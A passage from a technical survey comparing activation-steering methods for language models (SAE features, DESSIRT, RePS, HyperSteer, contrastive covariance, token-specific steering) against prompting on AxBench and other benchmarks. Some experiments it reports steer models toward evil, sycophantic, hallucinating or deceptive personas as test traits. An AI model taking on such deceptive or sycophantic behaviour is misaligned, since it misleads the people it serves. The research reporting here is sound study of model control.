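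| Mean-difference vector | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Features with the largest differences | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| The same, with neighbors | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

Plain selection beat the mean-difference vector in five of the six columns. Neighbors added much less, about 1.4 points on average over all four rules. They do seem to be useful features, though, since replacing them with random features from the same pool made all four rules do worse than plain selection on the toxicity task with Gemma.

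Some of the larger gains may come from stronger steering. On the film task with Llama, the selected features lowered the fluency score from 4.37 to 3.98. Another rule, which picks features by how much information they carry about the model's behavior, reached 65.6% with a fluency of 4.26, so lost fluency can't explain the whole advantage. The toxicity scores are less trustworthy because meaningless text counts as non-toxic. With too many features, Llama produced only such text and its success rate became abnormally high, so the researchers limited that method to 100 features.

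On the passage task with Gemma-2-2B, the plain mean-difference vector outscored the best feature-based method by only 0.25 points. The study did not include prompting.

### Choosing features jointly

Ranking features one by one ignores their overlap. Two features with nearly the same direction both get high scores, but the second adds little. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* accounts for this overlap with a method called DESSIRT.

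It describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active in them. If a feature is active with probability p in one set and q in another, its contribution to the distance between the sets is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. A feature that is active 80% of the time in one set and 20% in the other contributes 0.28 bits, while one at 60% and 40% contributes only 0.03.

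DESSIRT then estimates how this distance to the target texts would change if one added a combination of features, with strengths z:

J(z) ≈ constant + t·z + ½ zᵀQz

The vector t contains each feature's effect on its own, and the matrix Q contains the interactions between features. The algorithm starts with no features. At each step, it adds the feature that would reduce J the most, given those already chosen, and then solves for all the strengths again. It skips features that would move the activations too far from those on a reference set of texts.

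In the main test, the model had to write one question about a debate topic, and the methods had to make it a particular type of question, such as one about causes or about evidence. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, sorted each question into one of seven types. These are the shares that matched the target on Gemma-2-9B. DESSIRT and the amplification method of Zhao and colleagues both steered at layer 31:

| Question type | DESSIRT | Amplified features | Prompting |
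|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

DESSIRT beat prompting on five of the seven types, a very different result from AxBench's. This is probably partly because the tasks differ. Asking about causes instead of evidence comes naturally with any debate topic, while AxBench requires models to bring unrelated concepts into their answers.

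The setup also favoured steering. The table reports each steering method's best result across the strengths and other settings tried, counting only well-formed questions. The vectors came from at least 10,000 example questions per type, compared with 72 texts per concept in AxBench. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had also filtered those examples, so the vectors pushed towards what it classifies as each type. This may explain much of the gap on scope questions, where prompting did worst. Without scope questions, the averages are 0.949 for DESSIRT and 0.914 for prompting.

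The main results include no plain mean-difference vector. With that many examples, such a vector might also have beaten prompting, so the experiment can't show whether the dictionary was needed.

### Testing single features chosen with labels

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, ran a small search similar to the whole-dictionary search described earlier, with the Big Five personality traits as concepts. They wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the trait, such as extraverted and introverted behavior in the same situation. They shortlisted features that were active much more often on one side of the pairs, steered with each at a range of positive and negative strengths, and kept those that moved the replies steadily in the expected direction. Like the output score, this screen tests a feature's effect, but on the wanted trait rather than on particular tokens.

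On a personality questionnaire, the selected features could usually raise or lower a trait in an 8-billion-parameter model while keeping nearly all its answers valid. Mean-difference vectors worked well for agreeableness and openness. For extraversion and conscientiousness, they could shift the trait in only one direction and left the model unable to answer about 20% of the questions. For neuroticism, they left the model almost unable to produce meaningful output.

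That collapse suggests the vector was too strong. The researchers used ablations to choose a strength for the features, but took the strength for the mean-difference vectors from earlier work on other models. The experiment shows that labels and a steering test can find useful single features for broad traits, but it isn't good evidence that these features beat a well-tuned mean-difference vector. It did not compare the features with prompting.

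### Optimizing in feature space

The remaining approach changes a reply's feature activations step by step until they resemble those of the target examples. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, apply this to queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. They train a small SAE for each attention head, with 256 or 512 features, and average the feature activations of the labelled examples in each class k to get a prototype cₖ. The model writes a first reply, whose activations z they then adjust to increase

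P(target) = exp(−‖z − c_target‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²)

This sounds quite unlike adding a mean difference, but working out the gradient shows that the two are closely related:

gradient of log P(target) = 2(c_target − Σ P(k)cₖ)

The gradient depends on the activations z only through the probabilities. With two classes, it is 2(1 − P(target)) × (c_target − c_other), so every step follows the difference between the two class averages. The steps get shorter as P(target) approaches 1, so each reply gets its own steering strength. With more classes, the direction can also change from step to step.

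One test steered feedback on programming exercises towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering to creating. For the "Understand" level, the method scored 0.950 on AxBench's 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.752 for a mean-difference vector in the residual stream. But the same optimization applied directly to the queries, without an SAE, scored 0.907. The dictionary therefore accounts for 0.043 of the 0.198 improvement, and the rest comes from the optimization and the move to queries.

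The method had the highest score on five of the six levels, but GPT-4o classified only 25% of its replies as being at the intended level, and Claude only 27%. Guessing would give about 17%. The version without an SAE got 21% from both judges, and the mean-difference vector got 22% from GPT-4o and 25% from Claude.

In another test, three models had to find short, safe or long paths through a grid. For safe paths with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate was 4.2% with a mean-difference vector, 14.8% with optimization alone and 15.2% with optimization plus the SAE. Adding the SAE raised success in all nine combinations of model and path type, but by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

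Prompting succeeded on 3.7% of safe paths in this test. But the prompts contained solved examples, so the result is weak evidence about written instructions like those in AxBench. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas did not report a prompting score for feedback, where an instruction would be more natural.

### How much of the label-free advantage is left

Most of the hybrids, including FGAA and DESSIRT, need a trained SAE and, for each new concept, two or more groups of labelled texts, so they lose the SAE's advantage of not needing labelled examples. With the same texts, users could instead train a direction for its effect on replies, as ReFT-r1 does without a dictionary. Some studies of the hybrids include linear probes, which learn only to separate the groups of texts, but none includes ReFT-r1.

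SAE-TS is the exception, needing only a suitable feature and the map. It still beat mean-difference vectors on average, although those vectors came from small sets of examples. Each layer needs its own fitted map, and Soo and colleagues steered at layer 12 because no maps for other layers of their models were public. The dictionary may also lack the right feature. Chalnev and colleagues found no feature for London alone in their SAE for Gemma-2-9B, so they mixed features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

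For the methods that do use labels, a dictionary could still make the vector easier to inspect and correct. One could read the list of features, notice "travel writing", and delete it. In practice the lists are hard to judge. The top five features for toxicity in the neighbor-selection study included one about art and design and another about medical test results. In a separate safety experiment, six of DESSIRT's ten most influential features had no direct link to safety, and some of those six responded to phrases like "Thank you for sharing". Mayne and colleagues mention earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing features that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved steering. That is some support for editing by hand, but a feature that looks irrelevant may also be necessary for the vector to work.

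## Trained steering directions since AxBench

Since AxBench, researchers have found single steering directions that score considerably higher than ReFT-r1, the best single-direction method in the benchmark, including some at the layers where AxBench tested SAE features. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, compared with 0.894 for prompting. The higher scores matter because, if no direction could do much better than ReFT-r1, the low SAE scores might reflect a limit of adding a single vector and would be weak evidence against SAE dictionaries.

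### The vector that AxBench failed to train

The supervised steering vector, which is trained on replies that contain the concept, came last in AxBench with an average score of 0.026. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.650 for the same kind of vector, trained with the same loss for the same concepts and layers.

AxBench trained the steering vector at a fixed strength of 1. Researchers later drew a random strength between 2 and 20 during training instead, and tried 72 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

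Strength matters in training because activations are long vectors, so the vector added to them must also be long to have much effect. If that vector needs a length of 200, w has to grow to 200 through many small updates at a strength of 1, but only to 20 at a strength of 10. Without the random strengths, scores varied much more across combinations of settings.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a similar improvement from learning the strength α together with the direction. Training starts α at a multiple of √n, where n is the number of activations in the stream, and usually uses a higher learning rate for α than for the direction. Steering then uses the learned strength, with no search for each concept. The resulting vector scored 0.736 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.821 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.072 and 0.024 in AxBench.

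This largely settles why the supervised vector did so much worse than ReFT-r1, although both learn from replies. AxBench had trained the vector badly, so its last place doesn't show how well an added vector can perform.

### Preferred and dispreferred replies

Wu and colleagues also introduced a new loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has a request x, a reply y_c that contains the concept, and an ordinary reply y. With αw added to the activations, they compute

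Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) log P(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. The weight β is the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If the ordinary reply has a log-probability of −80 and a reply about the Golden Gate Bridge has one of −200, β is 120.

A second quantity, Δ⁻, reverses the preference. Here the method removes any positive component of the activations along w, and the ordinary reply should become the more probable one. Training minimizes

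−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

RePS raised the average over AxBench's four sites from 0.650 to 0.720. The gain at each site was between 0.04 and 0.10, far smaller than the gain from training the older loss properly. This may be partly because the large weight β puts most of the emphasis on making y_c probable, which the older loss also does. The two losses produced similar directions for the same concept.

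Preference data alone did not help BiPO, an earlier preference method, which averaged only 0.192 with a single vector. BiPO measures each reply's probability relative to the unsteered model's, and Wu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to its normal behavior.

RePS was also used to train LoRA and LoReFT, which can make more complex changes than adding one vector, and each was applied at four layers. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the single vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.757 for LoReFT and 0.631 for LoRA. On Gemma-3-27B, the vector scored 1.269 and LoRA 0.982. A longer search over settings might have helped the more complex methods, but a single vector was evidently flexible enough to compete with them.

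### Directions without examples of the concept

RePS needs 72 pairs of replies for each concept, whereas an SAE feature needs none. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting examples for each new concept by training a network that turns a concept's description into a steering vector. The network starts as a copy of Gemma. Training on about 16,000 concepts, with 72 examples each, adjusts it so that its vectors make replies with the concept more probable.

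The simplest version takes only the concept's description as input, so it produces one fixed vector per concept. On 500 concepts absent from its training data, it scored 0.373 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 20. SAE features scored 0.151 and 0.191 at the same layer in AxBench, though on different concepts.

A user of this network needs only a short description to steer towards a new concept, much like someone looking up an SAE feature by its label. But the network was trained on more than a million labelled replies about other concepts, some of which are probably close to the test concepts. Scores on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts.

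The strongest version also takes Gemma's activations on the user's request as input and outputs a new vector for each request. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.091 for concepts in its training data, about the same as prompting (1.075). For new concepts, it scored 0.934 and prompting scored 1.091. This version tests fixed directions less directly, because its vector can include information about how to fit the concept into a particular answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the network is also about as large as the model it steers.

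In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, vectors trained on only three examples per concept averaged 0.438 on ten concepts at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. SAE features scored 0.177 at the same layer, but on AxBench's full set of 500 concepts.

### Removing what other concepts share

The mean-difference vector can also be improved without training on replies at all. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses texts about other concepts to work out which parts of the vector to remove. It starts with the concept's displacement from the average of all the concept averages:

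δ = μ_target − μ_all

For each concept c, the method computes a matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_all)(h − μ_all)ᵀ over that concept's texts. This records the directions in which the texts lie far from the center. The method then forms

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

v = WWᵀδ

where the columns of W are the k leading eigenvectors of A, and r sets how heavily to penalize variation in the other concepts. The steering vector v keeps only the part of δ in directions where the target's texts stand out.

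In the guidebook example, suppose δ is (4, 2), with the second number tracking travel writing. If we ignore the spread among the bridge texts, S_target has rows (16, 8) and (8, 4). If the other texts vary little in the first number and a lot in the second, their average matrix might have rows (1, 0) and (0, 52). With r = 1, A has rows (15, 8) and (8, −48), and its leading eigenvector points along (8, 1). Projecting δ onto that direction gives about (4.2, 0.5). The push towards travel writing falls from 50% to 12.5% of the push towards the bridge.

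To test this, the researchers introduced such a confound for ten AxBench concepts by taking about 90% of the training texts from one cluster of topics. The unprojected vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected vector scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score with balanced topics.

In the main test, on 50 AxBench concepts and three models, the full method scored 0.36 to 0.47 higher than a plain mean-difference vector. Projection alone added 0.28 to 0.36. This supports the suspicion that poorly matched texts hurt DiffMean's results in AxBench. The method needs labelled texts about other concepts, but five to ten of these concepts were enough for most of the benefit.

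It still scored about 0.2 below prompting on AxBench, but it beat prompting on the study's other three benchmarks with all three models. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored 92.2 to prompting's 71.9 on TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers), 82.4 to 70.4 on personality traits (BIG5), and 89.4 to 76.7 on emotions. Prompting was a fairly weak baseline on these three benchmarks, since the prompt was a short instruction while the vectors had settings tuned for each concept. On TruthfulQA, the prompted Gemma did worse than the unsteered model, which scored 79.5.

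### Steering only the prompt

AxBench adds its vectors at every token of the prompt and the reply. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* instead trains vectors for four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. The model generates the reply without further intervention, but its attention layers still use the altered prompt tokens.

To isolate the effect of position, its researchers trained vectors for all tokens in the same way, with a preference loss and a learned strength:

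| Model and layer | All tokens | Four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 0.982 | 1.102 |

Position mattered little on the Gemma models but more on Qwen. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector scored about one standard error above prompting's 1.060, so the two are effectively tied.

Position matters much more for accuracy. On a short version of the GSM8K maths test, averaged over 50 steering concepts, Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of problems without steering and 88.6% with prompting. It solved 66.8% with the prompt-only vectors and 4.2% with the all-token vectors. Some of the grading was harsh, since the graders rejected replies that contained correct Python code but not the final number. Even so, the all-token vectors, which averaged 0.886 on AxBench, left the model almost unable to solve these problems.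 AxBench can miss such damage because it doesn't measure correctness.

The maths prompts were also much longer than AxBench's, at about 1,000 tokens. On the replies to these prompts, prompting had an overall steering score of 1.47 on Qwen and the prompt-only vectors scored 1.08, although the two methods had tied on AxBench.

Vectors clearly outperformed prompting when the user's request told the model to avoid the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score fell to 0.08, while the prompt-only vectors scored 0.60 and the all-token vectors 0.85.

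### The scores side by side

Each row gives prompting's score from the same paper. The judge is GPT-4o mini unless the last column names another.

| Method | Model and layer | Score | Prompting | Differences from AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePS, one vector | Gemma-2-2B, 10 | 0.756 | 0.698 | None |
| | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.606 | 0.731 | None |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.892 | 1.075 | None |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 0.624 | 1.072 | None |
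| | Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 1.230 | 1.486 | New model, 100 concepts, longer replies |
| | Gemma-3-27B, 24 | 1.269 | 1.547 | New model, 100 concepts, longer replies |
| HyperSteer, fixed vector | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.512 | 0.731 | None |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.751 | 1.075 | None |
| HyperSteer, fixed vector, new concepts | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.373 | 0.762 | Another 500 concepts |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.633 | 1.091 | Another 500 concepts |
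| HyperSteer, vector per request | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.742 | 0.731 | None |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 1.091 | 1.075 | None |
| Prompt-only vector | Gemma-2-2B, 10 | 0.803 | 0.698 | No strength search |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.905 | 1.075 | No strength search |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 | 1.102 | 1.060 | New model, 100 concepts, no strength search |
| Contrastive covariance | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.78 | 0.97 | New model, 50 concepts, Qwen judge |
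| | Qwen3-8B, 21 | 0.86 | 1.05 | New model, 50 concepts, Qwen judge |
| | Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 0.84 | 1.03 | New layer, 50 concepts, Qwen judge |

The contrastive covariance scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each concept's steering strength on the same replies that they scored. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a rerun of RePS at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B that scored 0.877 with the strength chosen on five instructions and tested on the other five, but 1.022 with the strength chosen on all ten test instructions. The inflation may be smaller for contrastive covariance, because its replies involved no random sampling. It should also affect the mean-difference vectors in the contrastive covariance study, but not prompting, which has no strength to choose.

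The Gemma-3 scores are not comparable with the Gemma-2 scores because Wu and colleagues changed the reply limit and improved the training data. Increasing the limit from 128 to 768 tokens raised prompting's scores. AxBench trains vectors for mathematical concepts on maths instructions but tests them on general requests, so Wu and colleagues trained the Gemma-3 vectors on general instructions for every concept.

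### The direction matters more than the addition

The cleanest comparison with SAE features is RePS on Gemma-2. Both methods add one direction at the same layer and at every token, and both search over 14 strengths. RePS scored 4.0 to 4.7 times as high as the SAE at all four sites. It also beat the rerun by Arad and colleagues, which was more favorable to SAEs and scored 0.293 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.387 at layer 31 before they filtered the features. Even with their strictest filter, which dropped many of the concepts, the SAE reached only 0.546 at layer 20, compared with 0.892 for RePS. Steering with a single added vector is therefore not the main reason SAE features score so low.

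A better vector closes more of the gap to prompting at some layers than at others. RePS closed all of it at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, nearly 80% at layer 20 of both models, and only 52% at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Adding a vector that late may itself make steering much less effective, or the training settings may have suited the earlier layers better.

The choice of which tokens to steer can't explain RePS's lead over AxBench's SAE features, because both methods steer all tokens. Steering only the prompt tokens with a trained vector, instead of all tokens, raised scores by 0.02 to 0.13 in the main tests of *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, and by up to 0.23 in a smaller test on ten concepts. An SAE feature might gain more from this change, but there is no particular reason to expect it, since the prompt-only and all-token vectors for the same concept pointed in quite different directions.

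Supervision is a much bigger difference. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies used to train the vectors, and it is also the judge. Sun and colleagues found that training on its replies gave better scores than training on Gemma's own, and one explanation they give is that the judge may prefer its own style. That preference is unlikely to account for a fourfold lead. The contrastive covariance vectors also scored well with a judge from another company, and they are built without rewarding any particular reply.

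The comparison therefore shows that good steering directions exist at these layers and that the SAE features chosen by label are usually not among them. It doesn't show that a dictionary learned without labels must steer badly. The trained vectors could also greatly reduce the compute needed to search the whole dictionary, because the search for each concept could start with the decoder directions closest to its trained vector.

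## Why prompting scores higher

Even well-trained steering vectors usually score below prompting on AxBench. Most of the reasons researchers have proposed for this apply to any added vector, so they can't explain why SAE features score so far below trained vectors.

### A task that suits instructions

AxBench scores an instruction-tuned model on both answering a request and working an unrelated concept into the answer. With prompting, the model only has to follow two instructions at once, which its developers trained it to do. A steering vector has to produce the same result in a model that has received only the request.

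If this explanation is right, prompting should gain from a model that follows instructions better. In the results of Wu and colleagues, its score did rise, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, break prompting's score down into the three ratings for the layer-20 concepts:

| Average rating for prompting | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
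|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.719 | 1.055 |
| Instruction | 1.760 | 1.858 |
| Fluency | 1.072 | 1.132 |

Most of the improvement is in the concept rating. The smaller model already stayed on topic, but it often ignored the extra instruction.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that prompting and supervised finetuning beat activation steering at adding a concept but fail at removing one. It also reports that instruction tuning makes models resistant to activation steering. AxBench tests only adding concepts, and only on instruction-tuned models, so both findings suggest that its set-up favors prompting.

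Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found a similar contrast between two formatting tasks. They had four models solve math problems and give the final answer in a typeset box or in plain text. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency. Steering also did better on a safety task, and prompting did well on sentiment and politeness.

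Prompting does even worse when instructions conflict, as in the AxBench variant where the user's request ruled out the concept. Prompting therefore leads on AxBench partly because the benchmark asks for things that the user hasn't ruled out and the model wasn't trained to avoid.

### A different push on each token

A prompt also changes a model's activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured how. They ran the same reply through a model twice, with and without the steering prompt, and subtracted:

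Δᵢ = (activation at token i with the steering prompt) − (activation at token i without it)

The size of Δᵢ varies a great deal between tokens, so prompting is not equivalent to adding a fixed vector. Prompting Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic produced a large change at some tokens and almost none at others. The change tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where a flattering reply could differ from an ordinary one. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives a related theoretical account, treating a prompt as temporary weight changes that differ from token to token.

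A fixed vector can't match a prompt's effect when that effect varies from token to token. Suppose a prompt shifts one token's activation by 6 along some direction and the next token's by 1, while steering shifts both by 3. Steering is then off by 3 at the first token, which is half the prompt's effect, and by 2 at the second, which is twice the effect. Leaving the second token unsteered would have been closer. Heyman and Vandeputte computed this relative error for real replies. When they added fixed vectors at a single layer, the error rose above 1 at that layer, meaning that steered activations were less like prompted ones than unsteered activations were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, apparently because the model moved some of the effect to more suitable tokens.

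Their own method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), varies the strength by token:

h + α λ(h) w, where λ(h) = ReLU(h · u + b)

The vector u and the constant b form a small detector that sets the steering strength for each token. In the two-number stream, with u = (0, 1) and b = −3, the state (2, 5) gets a strength of 2 and the state (2, 3) gets a strength of 0. The method is called rank-1 because the change always lies along w and only its length varies. PSR can steer one layer or all of them, with a separate direction and detector for each.

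They trained it in two ways. Imitation training minimizes the squared difference between the steered activations and those that a prompt produces. Likelihood training ignores the activations and makes replies with the concept more probable, much like the supervised steering vector. For comparison, they trained constant vectors in the same two ways. These are the AxBench scores at layer 20, or with all layers steered:

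| Layers and training | 2B, constant | 2B, token-specific | 9B, constant | 9B, token-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, imitation | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| One layer, likelihood | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| All layers, imitation | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |
| All layers, likelihood | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |

The all-layer version with imitation training scored higher than prompting on both models, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. It did so by expressing the concept more, though its responses were somewhat less relevant to the instructions. On the 2B model, its concept rating was 1.06, compared with 0.72 for prompting, and its instruction rating was 1.43, compared with 1.76.

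PSR can beat the prompting it imitates because it learns from examples of successful prompting. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the training replies to contain the concept, whereas Gemma often leaves it out when prompted.

Token-specific strength accounts for little of this success. It added 0.04 on average in the table's eight comparisons, while steering all layers instead of one added 0.25. With imitation training on Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector at a single layer did as well as its token-specific counterpart and much better than ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630. For AxBench, the number of layers and the training objective seem to matter more than varying the strength by token.

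Setting the steering strength separately for each token made more difference with personas. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The table gives average trait scores out of 100. All the vectors except the mean-difference ones were trained by imitation.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
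|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With one layer, varying the strength added about 15 points on average. With all layers, it added less than one.

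PSR was less successful on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. On average, four models followed 71.7% of the format instructions with prompting, 67.7% with the all-layer version of PSR using likelihood training, and 58.9% with the all-layer version using imitation training. For several kinds of instruction, imitation training hardly reduced the error, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along one direction.

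Some of the instructions also contain a number, such as "Include two sections". PSR learns one direction for each kind of instruction, so it has to use the same direction for two sections as for five. When Heyman and Vandeputte dropped the five kinds that need such details, the version with likelihood training averaged 75.8% and prompting 71.1%, although prompting kept a clear lead on Gemma-2-9B. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. With all kinds of instruction included, a prompt plus token-specific steering at one layer reached 87.9%, with slightly less coherent replies.

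### Steering through the context

A prompt acts only through the text before the reply, while AxBench's vectors act at every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu studied how far the two can be made equivalent.

In a transformer's attention layers, each token takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose one earlier token has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and an added prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they act like a single token with a weight of 4 and a value of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding a vector to the existing token can give it this combined weight and value, so that an attention head produces the same output as it would with the prompt. The match is exact for one reading token and for others that read the context similarly. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match became less accurate with longer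 prompts and with more steered tokens.

This led them to steer for only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of steering every token and harmed the models' accuracy on other questions less. In the formatting tasks, it still affected the final answer after long reasoning.

Continuous steering could therefore explain much of the harm that vectors do to a model's abilities. It probably explains less of the AxBench gap, since steering only four prompt tokens raised scores just slightly on the Gemma models.

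Added vectors may also put a model into states that it never reaches by reading text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that they almost always do. There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one set of activations, so the reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that is not one of them. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhu's result, which concerns the output of an attention head rather than the whole activation.

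The proof has little bearing on text quality, because it would hold even for a nudge too small to change a single word. Quality depends on how far the steered state is from ordinary ones, and there is some experimental evidence that this distance does harm. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), researchers steered the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SAE features, then used a generative model of its normal activations to move the steered ones back towards that range. This improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. The problem should affect any vector that needs a high strength, whether or not it comes from an SAE.

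### Broad targets and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering gets harder as the target becomes more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels. Level 1 specifies what to express, level 2 how to express it, and level 3 an exact piece of text the reply must contain. For example, a level 1 target is enthusiasm, the matching level 2 target is celebratory emphasis, and the level 3 target is the word "hooray".

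The scoring resembles AxBench's, but each rating goes from 0 to 4. Averaging the published scores over the three domains gives:

| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| | Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompting | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
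| | Mean-difference vector | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| | Mean-difference vector | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |

(In their text, Xu and colleagues give slightly different averages for Gemma. Mean-difference vectors fall from 2.76 at level 1 to 0.07 at level 3, and RePS from 2.94 to 1.72.)

Both kinds of vector roughly match prompting at level 1 and are a little behind at level 2, but their scores drop sharply at level 3. A prompt can contain the word "hooray", whereas a mean-difference vector computed from replies with and without the word almost never got the model to write it. RePS did better, so a single added vector can encode some of this detail if it is trained on its effect.

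Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting dominates on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. That is plausible, but specificity can't be the whole explanation. AxBench's judge checks for a concept rather than an exact string, so most of its targets are closer to levels 1 and 2 on SteerEval. Mean-difference vectors did well at those levels but still did badly on AxBench.

Two other differences probably helped the vectors on SteerEval. Its training replies come in pairs that differ as little as possible, unlike AxBench's, and its test questions fit the target's subject. Without steering, Gemma scored 1.19 at level 1, compared with 0.07 at level 3, so the model already partly meets the broad targets.

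Xu and colleagues did not test SAE features. Such features might be better at steering a model toward exact words than toward broad traits, because some of them, like the "hair" feature described earlier, strongly promote particular tokens.

### Personalities and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared mean-difference vectors with prompts on 50 behaviors. They steered layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and used short prompts of the form "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored the replies out of 100 for how well they showed each trait.

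| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. A vector for Marie Curie may change the style of a reply without adding facts about her life.

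The prompt itself gave little more than Marie Curie's name, and the model supplied her biography from what it had learned in training. If the explanation is right, reading a name leads the model to retrieve the associated facts, and adding a vector halfway through its layers doesn't. The experiment can't show this because it added vectors at only one layer, and a vector added earlier might have worked better. It is also unclear which texts to subtract to isolate Marie Curie, whereas introversion is an obvious contrast to extraversion.

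Steering did bring up facts in at least one case, when the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude to mention the bridge's toll. That model was much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and it had a feature specifically for the bridge.

Steering's small lead on personality would also disappear under AxBench's scoring. Across all behaviors, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance with prompting. The trait scores don't reflect this loss. Some of it may come from steering too strongly, since Bas and Novak tried a wide range of strengths.

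### Prior beliefs and evidence

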